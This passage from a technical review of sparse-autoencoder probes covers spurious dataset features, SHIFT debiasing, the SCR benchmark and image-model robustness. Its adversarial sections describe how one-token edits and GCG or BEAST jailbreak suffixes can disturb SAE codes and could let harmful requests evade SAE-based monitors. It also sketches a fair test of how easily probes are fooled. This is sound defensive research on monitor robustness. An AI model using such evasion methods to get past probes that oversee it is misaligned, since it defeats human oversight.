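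The paper concludes that spurious correlations are not the main reason SAE probes fail under its covariate shifts. The evidence supports this fairly well for "living room". It is weaker for the other seven shifted datasets, because the pruning test covers only two of them and no probe had more than eight features, while a probe with 128 could include far more irrelevant ones.

### Finding faults in datasets

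Interpreting features has been more useful for inspecting data than for repairing probes. One of the 113 tasks is to classify whether a person or ChatGPT-3.5 wrote a text. A single SAE feature that fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation reached an AUC of 0.82 on this task. Kantamneni and colleagues found that AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and human texts in a space, a difference that a probe reading only the last token could easily detect.

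They then tested whether finding it required an SAE. They ran the ordinary dense probe for this task over 2.8 million tokens of the Pile, a large public text collection, and found that most of the tokens with the highest average scores were punctuation. The dense probe's AUC on the original task was 0.975, but this result gives reason to doubt that it would stay that high on texts with the final character removed.

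A second case in the same paper concerns the benchmark itself. Three tasks ask for the topic of a news item, and the same feature was best on all three, with an AUC of about 0.99 each time. That feature also scored 1.000 on a task whose label, judging by its name, is whether a passage is short. Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that it separates the texts by length and list the result as spurious. A probe of either kind could therefore score nearly perfectly on these news tasks without detecting the topic, and its score would be weak evidence of how well it would do on news from another source.

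The automatic descriptions are misleading. The length feature's description mentions mathematical and programming notation, and the punctuation feature's mentions statistical data and measurements. The researchers found out what the features do by looking at where they fire.

#### Wrong labels

Features can also reveal wrong labels. In CoLA, a dataset of sentences labeled as grammatical or not, one feature that seemed to fire on ungrammatical text had an AUC of only 0.76, and many of the sentences labeled grammatical on which it fired were plainly ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 sentences. The majority vote differed from the official label on 25% of them, compared with 13% in an earlier check with native speakers.

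They then treated the vote as the truth. The one-feature classifier, a 128-feature SAE probe and a dense probe had about the same overall accuracy. On the sentences with wrong labels, the single feature did best and the dense probe did considerably worse than both SAE classifiers. Given the similar overall accuracy, the single feature must have done worse than the dense probe on the correctly labelled sentences. Still, the result fits the idea that wrong labels affect an SAE feature less because the labels are used only to select it. Most of the sentences that the dense probe classified as ungrammatical, despite their labels, were also truly ungrammatical, so a dense probe can help find wrong labels too.

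#### Formatting differences in DeepMind's data

Smith and colleagues found a similar problem while preparing their test of harmful intent. One of the best features for separating harmful requests in HarmBench from harmless ones in Alpaca seemed to respond to question marks. Alpaca included questions, whereas every harmful example was an instruction. The datasets also differed in details such as whether a request ended in a bracket. The team gave both datasets the same formatting before training its final probes.

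Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have noticed the problem with dense probes alone, unless they had read the data by hand, though they expect that the method Kantamneni and colleagues used would have worked. Because the cleaning presumably helped the dense probe too, their comparison somewhat understates the value of SAEs. They note that the SAE can come from a different model than the one being probed, because the faults are in the data. A team with no SAE for its own model could inspect its training set with Gemma 2 and the public Gemma Scope SAEs.

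The dense method gives each text one score, so it shows the strongest cue and may hide the others. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about the paper, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels argue that the dense method would probably miss a spurious feature that was only the second or third most relevant. They also found the SAE method considerably easier in practice, because websites such as Neuronpedia already show where each feature fires. These arguments come from experience, and neither group has measured how many faults each method finds in a given time.

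### Removing an attribute with SHIFT

In 2024, Sam Marks and his colleagues had already run the kind of test he wanted, in which people choose a probe's features. Their method is called SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming).

Their data were short biographies from a collection called Bias in Bios, with labels for profession and gender. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could learn gender instead of profession and still be right every time. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The probe was a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, averaged over all tokens. SHIFT then has four steps:

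1. Estimate which SAE features, at any point in the model before the probe, contribute most to the probe's accuracy. For Pythia this gave 67 features.
2. Have a person look at the texts on which each feature fires and decide whether it is relevant to the task. The person judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, many because they responded to gender.
3. Set those features to zero inside the running model, so that the probe reads altered activations.
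4. Optionally, retrain the probe on the same biased biographies, using the altered activations.

The final classifier is a dense probe because it takes activations, not features, as input. The SAEs serve only to edit those activations. No stage of the method requires biographies of female professors or male nurses.

The critique *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* later reran parts of the experiment and added a much simpler baseline that deletes the gendered words. The table combines its results with the original ones for Pythia-70M, all on the balanced test set.

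| Method | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Biased probe, no correction | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT, 55 features removed | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Removing 55 neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 41.5% |
| Removing only the 10 features just after the embedding layer | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Removing only the other 45 features | 84% | 58.5% |
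| Deleting gendered words from the biographies, probe on layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Probe trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% |

SHIFT with retraining nearly matched a probe trained on balanced data. Retraining on the biased biographies could have brought the bias back if the model still carried enough information about gender, but the retrained probe's predictions agreed with gender only 52.0% of the time, about chance, compared with 87.4% for the original probe. Removing the same number of randomly chosen features had almost no effect. Removing neurons instead of features worked poorly, even with labels from the balanced set to guide the choice, because the neurons that carried gender also carried profession.

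On Gemma-2-2B, removing 43 of 46 features raised worst-group accuracy from 18.2% to only 50.0%, since little was left for the probe to use. Retraining the probe raised it to 92.9%, close to the 93.1% of a probe trained on balanced data.

#### Deleting words instead

The word-deletion baseline undermines the claim that SAEs were needed. An ordinary probe on layer 1, trained on biographies with pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" removed, did as well as SHIFT with retraining. Most of SHIFT's gain came from the ten features just after the embedding layer, which can represent little more than individual words because the model has not yet combined words with their context.

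The word-deletion baseline reached only 86.5% accuracy on layer 4, the layer that SHIFT used. It also works only if one already knows that gender is the problem and which words signal it.

A commenter replying to the critique accepts its main point. In the commenter's view, SHIFT worked as intended, because removing the features took away enough information about gender that the probe couldn't relearn it, but it did not beat a simple alternative. The commenter worries that SHIFT may have succeeded here only because it amounted to deleting gendered words, in which case it would fail wherever word deletion fails. The 45 other features are very weak evidence against this, because removing them alone also raised worst-group accuracy from 24.4% to 58.5%. The commenter still defends SHIFT's main advantage, its ability to reveal correlations nobody had suspected.

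The academic-formatting feature had the same advantage, since nobody at Anthropic would have thought to delete requests for an abstract before seeing the feature. The critique proposes harder tests in which a list of words would not be enough, because the probe must rely on something the model computes from context, such as whether a statement is deceptive.

### Scoring SAEs by how well they remove an attribute

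*SAEBench* turns SHIFT into an automatic score called spurious correlation removal (SCR). A linear probe learns an intended label from data in which a second attribute is correlated with it, such as profession with gender. Another probe learns the second attribute. The benchmark then ranks the SAE's features by how much they contribute to this attribute probe, sets the top few to zero, and measures the first probe's accuracy on balanced data. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the three accuracies that enter the score:

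SCR = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

A_base is the accuracy of the biased probe, A_abl is its accuracy after the removal, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a probe trained on balanced data. A score of 1 means the removal recovers all the accuracy lost to the correlation, and 0 means it recovers none.

In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), the procedure for computing the score adds the SAE error back after removing the features, so the removal changes nothing else. Any gender information that the SAE failed to capture therefore stays in the activations, and the probe can still use it. The procedure also doesn't retrain the biased probe, which affects what the score measures too.

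On the SCR scale, the human-guided SHIFT results would score 0.86 on Pythia-70M and 0.30 on Gemma-2-2B before retraining, and about 1 on both after retraining. Without retraining, the Gemma features would therefore score poorly even though they were a good choice for removal.

SCR also replaces the person with labels for the unwanted attribute. This makes it easy to run on many SAEs, but unlike SHIFT, it can't find a correlation that nobody has labelled. Its formula also doesn't compare the SAE with other methods, such as deleting words, so a high score means only that the SAE isolates the attribute well.

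Researchers now use SCR mostly to compare SAE designs. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that its training method beat the standard SAE at every level of sparsity on Pythia-160M with 65,000 features, and suggests that the benefit grows as fewer features are allowed to fire. Small differences in SCR deserve caution, though. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) found that the score depends on the L1 penalty and batch size used to train the internal probes. The number of removed features also varies, from 2 to 500 in the default settings, so two papers can report different scores for the same SAE even if neither made an error.

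Image datasets with group labels allow a more direct test because worst-group accuracy is the usual measure for them. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) trained an autoencoder with the group labels to put core image features in one part of the code and spurious features in another. Linear classifiers on the core part had significantly better worst-group accuracy. With an ordinary SAE, the labels can instead guide which features to remove. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) splits the training images by whether the unwanted attribute is present and removes the features whose average value is higher by some threshold when it is present. One of its two threshold settings prioritizes the worst group and allows a loss of up to 4% in accuracy on the other groups.

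## Adversarial edits to text

Bricken and colleagues found their academic-formatting attack by reading the texts on which a probe's features fired. Li and colleagues instead built an automated search that changes a single token of a text to disturb its SAE code as much as possible. These edits often replace most of the features that fire, but that alone does not show that they would fool a classifier.

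### Two kinds of fragility

Li and colleagues start from an imaginary ideal: a map that assigns each text the concepts it really contains. An SAE falls short of this ideal if two texts with nearly the same concepts get very different codes, or if two unrelated texts get nearly the same code. With d_c for the distance between concepts and d_z for the distance between codes, the two failures are:

d_c(c₁, c₁′) < ε_c but d_z(z₁, z₁′) > δ_z

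d_c(c₁, c₂) > δ_c but d_z(z₁, z₂) < ε_z

The ε thresholds set what counts as close, and the δ thresholds set what counts as far apart. Either failure would make a monitor built on the SAE less reliable. With the first failure, the monitor might flag a request but miss the same request in slightly different words. With the second, a harmful request could get the code of a harmless one.

Nobody can measure distances between ideal concepts, so Li and colleagues count edited tokens instead. They assume that the concept distance always lies between two fixed multiples of the edit distance. This is only roughly true. Inserting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete paraphrase changes nearly every token without changing the meaning. For a one-token edit, the assumption implies that the text still means nearly the same thing, which needs to be checked.

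The untargeted and targeted attacks described in the first section each test for one of these failures. Either attack can be applied to the whole set of firing features or to one chosen feature, giving four settings.

In an early version of *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the adversary could append up to three tokens. In the final version, published in the March 2026 proceedings of the computational-linguistics conference EACL, Li and colleagues allow only one changed token. For a text of n tokens, they run n attacks that each replace the token at one position, plus one that appends a token, and average the results over all n + 1. This average understates what an adversary who can choose the position could do. An attack that can switch off a feature from 9 of 16 positions counts as 56% successful, though the adversary needs only one position that works.

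### The concept overlap ratio

To compare two codes, Li and colleagues take the k strongest features of each and compute the share they have in common:

overlap(z, z′) = (number of features in the top k of both) / k

Here k is the number of features that fire on the unrelated target text. The distance between two codes is 1 minus their concept overlap. Concept overlap tends to be higher than the Jaccard overlap used in Karne's language tests. For example, two sets of 100 features that share 50 have a concept overlap of 50% but a Jaccard overlap of 33%.

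The toy spam filter shows how the ratio relates to a classifier's decision. Suppose k is 4, the filter again uses only the features for offers of money (A) and greetings by name (B), and its score is 0.4 × A − 1.1 × B + 0.5.

| | Four strongest features | Overlap with original | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Offer of money (5), English prose, exclamation marks, business letter | 100% | 2.5 | Spam |
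| First edit | Offer of money (5), program code, file names, capital letters | 25% | 2.5 | Spam |
| Second edit | Greeting by name (2), English prose, exclamation marks, business letter | 75% | −1.7 | Legitimate |

The first edit destroys most of the code and leaves the verdict alone. The second replaces one feature and lets the spam through.

### What the search optimises

The overlap ratio is based on a count, so it stays the same under small changes and then jumps, and gradient-based search can't use it directly. Li and colleagues instead use a smooth substitute, the cosine similarity between the two texts' pre-activations, which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The search uses the substitute to find promising tokens and the true overlap ratio to choose among them. When the attack targets a single feature, the search chooses by that feature's rank among all the SAE's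 features. The attack is white-box and adapts Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which other researchers designed to find text that makes chat models comply with harmful requests.

None of these quantities involves a label or a probe's score.

### How far one token moves the code

The experiments used Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B with JumpReLU SAEs and Llama-3-8B with TopK SAEs. The texts came from four datasets:

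- AdvBench, which contains harmful instructions, paired with harmless prompts
- AG News, with business headlines paired with sports headlines
- SST2, with positive film reviews paired with negative ones
- Art & Science, a generated set of sentences about the arts paired with sentences about technology

For each combination of dataset, model and SAE, Li and colleagues picked 200 pairs of texts whose SAE codes overlapped by less than 30%, or 35% for the smallest model. They added "The previous sentence is about" after every text and read the code at the end, so that the model's activations would summarise the sentence.

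With Gemma-2-9B and AdvBench, one edit reduced the overlap with the original text to roughly 20–30%. The chosen pairs of unrelated texts started below 30%, so an edited text overlapped with its original about as little as these unrelated texts overlapped with each other. In the targeted setting, one token nearly doubled the overlap with the unrelated text. Results on the other datasets and models were similar.

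Individual features were also easy to change. When Li and colleagues chose features that fired on one text of a pair but not on the other, they could flip more than 60% of them, and about 90% of those they wanted to switch off. In the headline "Colgate to cut workforce", replacing "to" with "mycelium" moved one feature from 4th to 1,247th place among the SAE's 131,000 features. The researchers also picked two features with clear descriptions on Neuronpedia, one of which fires on verbs such as "hurled" and "fled". In a sentence about a man who "was stabbed several times" and then hurled a radio, replacing "several" with "Mesozoic" switched that feature off at the word "hurled", which was unchanged. Both examples are selected successes, so they don't show how often such edits work.

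The search failed everywhere in one setting, where it tried to switch on the features that were weakest on a text. This is probably because many of those features are dead, meaning they never fire.

Untargeted edits did more damage in later layers, while targeted edits did less. In the early version of the study, which gives exact figures, appending one token left 22% of the original features in place at layer 10 of Gemma-2-9B and 6% at layer 40. Li and colleagues suggest that late layers represent more abstract and distributed information, which is easier to disrupt than to steer towards a chosen pattern.

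Compute limited all these attacks, which ran on a single graphics processor. Li and colleagues expect that a longer search would do more harm.

#### Has the text really stayed the same?

Some edits change the meaning of the text as well as its SAE features. To make "Federated sales decline in August" resemble a sports headline, the search replaced "sales" with "defenses", which raised the feature overlap with the sports headline from 27.1% to 61.3%. "Defenses" is common in sports reporting, so part of that rise may come from the SAE correctly detecting a sports word. The headline "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views" kept only 23.8% of its features when "UITableView" replaced "Depot". "UITableView" is a term from iPhone programming, so a program-code feature that fires on the edited headline is correct.

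The early version tested whether the edits changed how the model summarised the texts. Every text ended with "The previous sentence is about", so the model's continuation was a summary. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the summaries before and after the edit had the same main topic, and they did in 93–100% of the successful attacks sampled. In one exception, Gemma-2-9B summarised a sentence about a civil-rights statue as being about differential geometry after three tokens were appended. The judge agreed with human labels on 98 of 100 pairs.

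A stable summary shows that the edit preserved the topic, but not that the model's activations hardly changed. The SAE code describes those activations, including whatever they contain about the odd new word.

### Why a synonym changes so much and flips nothing

To test how the SAEs respond to harmless edits, Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. The average feature overlap with the original was between 66.2% and 73.4%, depending on the model and SAE, so about 30% of the features changed without any attack. For both Gemma models, the overlap was slightly lower with the wider SAE than with the narrower one. However, the synonyms flipped none of the individual features that the researchers had selected.

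The tested features were the strongest and weakest on each text, which explains much of the contrast. The strongest are far above the cutoff, and the weakest are far below it or dead. Features near the cutoff can therefore account for all the turnover even if the test included none of them.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this directly on TopK SAEs in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. They ran texts and their paraphrases through GPT-2, averaged the activations over each text, and recorded how far each firing feature's pre-activation was above the TopK cutoff. On the paraphrase, 94.1% of the features closest to the cutoff stopped firing, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. JumpReLU features have a similar weakness near their thresholds, as in the earlier example of the feature at 2.10.

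How often a feature fires also affected whether it survived a paraphrase. Huang and colleagues call a feature rare if it fires on between 0.5% and 5% of inputs and common if it fires on at least half. In an SAE with 3,072 features and k = 32, an active rare feature survived a paraphrase 65.0% of the time and an active common one 99.8%. With 12,288 features and k = 128, the figures were 58.5% and 95.6%. Huang and colleagues trained SAEs with every combination of three widths and three values of k and found that k caused the decline. Survival of rare features fell from 64.5% at k = 32 to 49.7% at k = 128 and hardly depended on width.

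This finding complicates advice from the controlled comparisons, where probes did better on SAEs with a higher L0. A detector for something unusual, such as requests about weapons, probably needs features that are rare in ordinary text, and those are the features that a higher k makes less stable under rewording. Nobody has tested whether the gain in ordinary accuracy is worth the loss of stability. The loss also varies between models. Rare features survived 93–99% of the time in Huang and colleagues' SAEs for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only about 65–67% of the time in those for Gemma-2-9B.

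Huang and colleagues also tried to make SAE features survive paraphrasing. They added a training penalty that applies when a feature active on the original text falls below its nearest competitors on the paraphrase. On new texts, this raised the survival rate of rare features in GPT-2 from 46.7% to 55.5% and barely affected reconstruction. The gain was 1.7 points on Qwen and zero on Gemma. The penalty targets ordinary paraphrases, and it is unknown whether the improvement would withstand a deliberate search for adversarial edits. Survival is also not always desirable, because a feature that represents a particular wording should stop firing when the wording changes.

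### What the attacks mean for classification

Li and colleagues tested whether their edits had damaged the language model's activations or only the SAE code. For each model and dataset, they trained a dense probe to detect the property the original texts shared, such as being harmful. Every probe was at least 90% accurate on the original texts. They then ran the probes on 600 edited texts. The table shows how many percentage points the false-negative rate, the share of positive texts that a probe misses, rose after the edits.

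| Dataset | Property | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Harmful request | +2.3 | +0.8 | 0.0 |
| AG News | Business headline | +1.8 | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| SST2 | Positive review | +4.5 | +1.5 | +2.3 |
| Art & Science | About the arts | +1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Most of these increases are small enough to be noise. If a probe misses about 5% of texts, the standard error of that rate on 600 texts is about 0.9 points. Evidently, a linear classifier could still read the label from the activations after the edit.

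The experiment doesn't show that dense probes resist adversarial edits or that SAE probes don't. The search optimized edits to disturb the SAE code, not to fool the dense probe, so the dense probe's errors are a side effect. Similarly, a spammer who tests messages against one filter will get few of them past a different filter, whichever is better.

The paper doesn't report accuracy for an SAE probe either, even in its appendices. It reports how many features changed and how often chosen features flipped under attack.

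Some of the results hint at how an SAE probe would fare. In the early version of the study, attacks switched off only 23–34% of the features they targeted when those were a text's strongest, but 82–95% when the targeted features fired on one text and not on its unrelated partner. The researchers think that many of the strongest features fire on almost any text. Such features can't separate the classes, so a probe would rely on features that fire on harmful requests and not on harmless ones, which are much closer to those the attacks switched off easily.

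However, the attacks targeted one feature at a time. A probe on 16 features can still classify correctly after losing one, and changing a single token may not switch off several at once. Features with a large difference in class means also tend to have large values, which puts them far from the cutoff, where paraphrases, at least, did little harm. Li and colleagues mostly read the SAE code after the end of the text, where a changed word anywhere can have an effect. A max-pooled probe would also include the tokens before the edit, which are unaffected.

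All the edited texts in the false-negative check were positives, so the check also doesn't show whether an edit could make a harmless request look harmful. This matters to a service that blocks whatever its probe flags.

### A fair adversarial comparison

To test whether SAE probes or dense probes are harder to fool, one would have to attack both with equal effort. Both should be trained on the same layer of the same model with the same labelled texts, and the dense probe should be strong, for the reasons given in the controlled comparisons. An adversary then edits positive texts separately for each probe to lower its score. Both attacks should be allowed the same number of edits, say one changed token, and the same number of candidate texts.

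The outcome is each probe's AUC on the edited positives and unedited negatives, compared with its AUC before the attack. Scoring each set of edits with the other probe too would show whether the probes share weaknesses, as they did in the academic-formatting attack.

A hypothetical example shows why edits need to target each probe separately. Suppose an SAE probe and a dense probe both score 0.97 on unedited text. Edits aimed at the SAE probe lower its score to 0.70 and the dense probe's to 0.94, while edits aimed at the dense probe lower its score to 0.65. Someone who ran only the first attack would choose the dense probe, even though it is easier to defeat when targeted directly. An adversary who knows which probe is in use will target it, so the relevant comparison is between 0.70 and 0.65.

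Attacking two probes equally hard is more difficult than giving both attacks the same edit budget. An SAE's activation cutoff gives a gradient-based search little information, so the search may fail against an SAE probe even when successful edits exist. Attacking both probes with a second search that uses only their scores would guard against this. A baseline of random out-of-place words would also help by showing how much of the damage comes from the search itself. The synonym test can't show this because a synonym is a much milder edit than an out-of-place word such as "mycelium".

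Someone also has to confirm that each edited text still fits its original label, since an edit that turns spam into something harmless isn't a successful attack.

An adversary can add more than one token to a message, so the comparison should include longer additions. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), adding context or wrapper text to a prompt changed the set of firing features more than small local edits did.

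The image experiments of Steunou and colleagues, described earlier, had much of this structure, but they compared sparse PCA with ordinary PCA and did not test SAEs.

### Attacks on a model with an SAE inside it

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal, 2026) studies language models rather than classifiers, but its experiment comes close to the matched attacks described above. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal inserted an SAE at one layer of a chat model, so that later layers worked from the reconstruction ĥ instead of the activations h. They then attacked the model with and without the SAE, using searches for a suffix that gets the model to comply when appended to a harmful request. The success rate is the share of about 218 harmful requests that drew a harmful answer.

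When GCG generated suffixes specifically for each system, its median success rate across six models was 55% without the SAE and 19% with it. The per-model results give slightly different medians, about 53% and 20%. BEAST, another search method, succeeded 19% of the time without the SAE and 10% with it.

| Model | No SAE, no suffix | SAE, no suffix | No SAE, suffix made for it | SAE, suffix made for the model without SAE | SAE, suffix made for the model with SAE |
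|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 13.8 | 8.3 | 53.2 | 7.1 | 23.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.6 | 1.8 | 77.3 | 9.2 | 38.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 52.8 | 33.5 | 74.8 | 38.5 | 41.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.8 | 26.1 | 49.5 | 22.5 | 14.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.6 | 10.1 | 43.1 | 18.1 | 5.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.6 | 16.1 | 53.2 | 9.6 | 16.1 |

Suffixes also transferred less well between models when both contained SAEs. A GCG suffix made for one model worked on another 2.65% of the time at the median, compared with 8.75% for ordinary models.

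#### The effect of sparsity

The fewer features the SAE allowed to fire, the less often transferred attacks worked. On Gemma-2-9B, GCG suffixes made for the ordinary model succeeded on the model with the SAE at these rates:

| L0 of the inserted SAE | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 11 | 0.9% |
| 36 | 3.2% |
| 68 | 14.4% |
| 138 | 15.6% |
| 310 | 21.2% |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate rose from 0.5% with 32 or 64 active features to 2.3% with 128 or 256. These rates correspond to one and five successes out of 218 requests, so most of the evidence for a trend comes from Gemma.

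The choice of SAE can matter more than its sparsity. At layer 19 of the same Llama model, the transferred attack succeeded 22.5% of the time with one published SAE and at most 2.3% with the others. The layer also mattered. On Gemma-2-9B, the success rate was 0.9% with the SAE at layer 5 but 51.4% at layer 35. On Qwen2.5-7B, an SAE at layer 23 gave no protection.

Saiyed and colleagues attribute the results to a bottleneck, in which an attack has to pass through a small number of features and so has fewer ways to steer the model. They deny that the SAE merely hides gradients from the attack's search, because the SAE is differentiable and the search could use gradients computed through it.

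The results on the two Llama models cast doubt on the SAE's apparent defence against adversarial suffixes. On both, suffixes made for the model with the SAE worked less well than suffixes made for the model without it, and less well than no suffix. An adversary could always use either of those alternatives, so the search tailored to the SAE was missing attacks that existed. Measurements of the search on Llama-3.1-8B fit this reading. With the SAE in place, successive steps pointed in more similar directions and the search ended further from its goal, which Saiyed and colleagues describe as stagnation. They also report that the defence held when they ran the search three times as long, but the success rates they cite for this are for suffixes made for the model without the SAE.

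#### The cost to normal use

The study's only measure of clean performance is how often a model complies with harmful requests that have no adversarial suffix. Inserting the SAE lowered this rate for five of the six models, for example from 29.6% to 1.8% on Gemma-2-9B, but raised it from 18.8% to 26.1% on Llama-3.1-8B. The paper treats such rises as a sign of harm to the model and recommends middle layers as the best compromise.

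A fall is ambiguous, however, because the model might refuse more often or might be too impaired to write a useful answer to anything. We can't tell which happened because the study includes no test on ordinary questions. The effect of sparsity is uncertain for the same reason. An SAE with an L0 of 11 probably reconstructs the activations much worse than one with an L0 of 310, so the pattern on Gemma may partly reflect how badly each SAE damaged the model.

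The result also depended on how the answers were judged. On 1,500 ready-made attack prompts, the average success rate fell from 23.2% to 16.0% with the HarmBench classifier and from 44.8% to 41.4% with WildGuard, another classifier. A simple check for refusal phrases showed no improvement.

#### Whether features could reveal an attack

These experiments don't show whether an SAE probe resists attack, since a suffix that makes a model comply need not change a classifier's output. But Saiyed and colleagues also compared the strongest SAE features on adversarial suffixes with those on random text. The average Jaccard overlap was 0.36 between two suffixes and 0.09 between a suffix and a random text. They conclude that attacks converge on a shared set of features, but random texts overlapped with each other almost as much, at 0.33. The low overlap between the two groups is more relevant to classification,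 because it suggests that a probe on SAE features could tell suffixes from ordinary text. Saiyed and colleagues didn't train such a probe, and their searches didn't penalise suffixes that one would catch.

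## Experiments with image models

Researchers who test probes on text mostly have to make their own shifted data, for example by translating prompts or rewriting requests. Image researchers can use public test sets whose labels match those of ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They also have standard methods for altering an image so that a model misclassifies it.

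### Accuracy on shifted images

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, compared linear classifiers on SAE features with linear classifiers on raw activations. They used three image models: DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder, CLIP, which learned to match images with their captions, and a ResNet trained only on ImageNet. Each model summarises an image as one vector. The researchers trained an SAE on these vectors for the ImageNet training images, then fitted a classifier on all the SAE's features to predict the class. Four test sets have the same classes but different images:

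- ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 new photographs with the same mix of classes.
- ImageNet-Sketch has 50,000 pencil sketches.
- ImageNet-A has 7,500 unaltered photographs selected because they are hard to classify.
- ImageNet-R has 30,000 artistic renditions, such as paintings, cartoons and sculptures.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The first four rows are methods that fine-tune a pretrained model, which Olson and colleagues list for comparison.

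| Method | ImageNet validation | V2 | Sketch | A | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 72.7 | 65.6 | 48.6 | 49.4 | 76.3 |
| WiSE-FT | 73.9 | 66.7 | 49.7 | 49.7 | 77.1 |
| LP-FT | 71.7 | 62.7 | 43.4 | 40.5 | 69.8 |
| FLYP | 73.3 | 65.4 | 49.2 | 49.4 | 77.1 |
| DINOv2, raw activations | 83.2 | 75.0 | 62.2 | 58.2 | 75.2 |
| DINOv2, SAE features | 83.8 | 75.5 | 63.4 | 61.8 | 66.3 |
| CLIP, raw activations | 79.7 | 70.2 | 53.5 | 42.1 | 57.5 |
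| CLIP, SAE features | 81.9 | 72.5 | 53.8 | 39.6 | 55.8 |
| ResNet, raw activations | 80.1 | 68.6 | 28.8 | 5.0 | 27.3 |
| ResNet, SAE features | 78.3 | 66.4 | 25.4 | 2.6 | 23.2 |

The fine-tuning rows are of little use for judging SAEs, because a linear classifier on DINOv2's raw activations beats all four methods on every dataset except ImageNet-R. The useful comparison is between the two classifiers on the same model.

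Olson and colleagues report in their abstract that SAE features improve out-of-distribution generalisation, but their results are more mixed. SAE features did better in five of the twelve shifted comparisons and worse in seven. They lowered the average score over the four shifted sets on every model, from 67.6% to 66.7% on DINOv2, from 55.8% to 55.4% on CLIP and from 32.4% to 29.4% on ResNet.

Some of the gains reflect better classification of photographs in general, not greater robustness. CLIP's classifier improved by 2.4 points on ImageNet-V2, but it also improved by 2.2 points on the ordinary validation images. The best evidence for robustness is that DINOv2's classifier gained 3.6 points on ImageNet-A and only 0.6 on ordinary images, though it lost 8.8 points on ImageNet-R.

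Olson and colleagues think the SAE hurt ResNet because that model's representations are specific to ImageNet, but that can't explain why DINOv2 did so much worse on ImageNet-R. An SAE trained only on photographs might encode art badly, though this one helped slightly on pencil sketches.

#### The effect of sparsity

The researchers trained SAEs with seven levels of sparsity, three widths and three designs (ReLU, TopK and Gated). DINOv2's accuracy on shifted images stayed about the same over a range of settings, while CLIP's fell when the SAE was very sparse. The design made little difference to classification. SAEs trained without a sparsity penalty gave about the same results as raw activations, so the differences in the table probably come from sparsity and not just from the wider vector.

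In another test, they fitted the classifier to the features' pre-activations, as Heindrich and colleagues did for answerability. This raised ImageNet accuracy for the sparsest SAEs, so the encoder directions of those SAEs still captured class information that setting most features to zero had removed.

#### Were the baselines equally tuned?

Every linear classifier was trained with the same settings, but those settings may not have suited them equally well. An SAE code is at least eight times as wide as the original vector and mostly zero, so the best learning rate for one may be poor for the other. Olson and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that more tuning might raise the baseline's score, and that they lacked the compute to try it. The SAE rows also show one setting from a large sweep, which the baseline did not have. Most of the SAE's gains are between 0.3 and 2.4 points, and better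 tuning could plausibly add that much to a baseline. Some of the text comparisons had the same weakness.

### Why images might suit SAE features

Part of the apparent advantage may come from the SAEs' training data. Olson and colleagues trained their SAEs on the same ImageNet images as their classifiers, and they speculate that this made the classes easier to fit. Fine-tuning on chat data also helped Smith and colleagues' SAE probes, so a closer match between the SAE's and the classifier's training data seems to matter.

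The labels may also match the features better. ImageNet classes are mostly visible objects. In one late layer of DINOv2, Olson and colleagues found 90 features that each fire on exactly the classes in some larger category, such as sharks and rays, woodwind instruments or warships. Harmful intent had no comparable feature in Gemma. The image classifiers also used every feature instead of the best 16, so they didn't depend on finding the right few.

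Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, had earlier found a clearer advantage for SAE features when some training labels were wrong. They trained a small ResNet without labels, added a TopK SAE and fitted linear classifiers on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. With correct labels, the classifier on SAE features was 66.2% accurate and the one on dense features 66.8%. When they replaced 10% to 40% of the labels with random wrong ones, the SAE classifier was ahead by 0.4 to 2.2 percentage points. With 90% replaced, it was 45.9% accurate and the dense classifier 34.4%.

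Kantamneni and colleagues found no such benefit on text, even with up to half the labels flipped. The number of classes may explain the difference. If 90% of the labels in a 100-class task are wrong, the right label still appears on 10% of a class's images and each wrong one on about 0.9%. This leaves a clear signal along with a lot of noise that a classifier can overfit. In a yes-or-no task, flipping half the labels leaves no signal at all, so researchers can't test this much noise.

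Zhang and colleagues also added random noise to the test images. The SAE classifier did better than the dense one, and its lead grew as the noise increased. They suggest that when each feature stands for one concept, the classes lie further apart and the classifier is less likely to fit noise. Their evidence for this comes from a toy model, and the network was far weaker than DINOv2.

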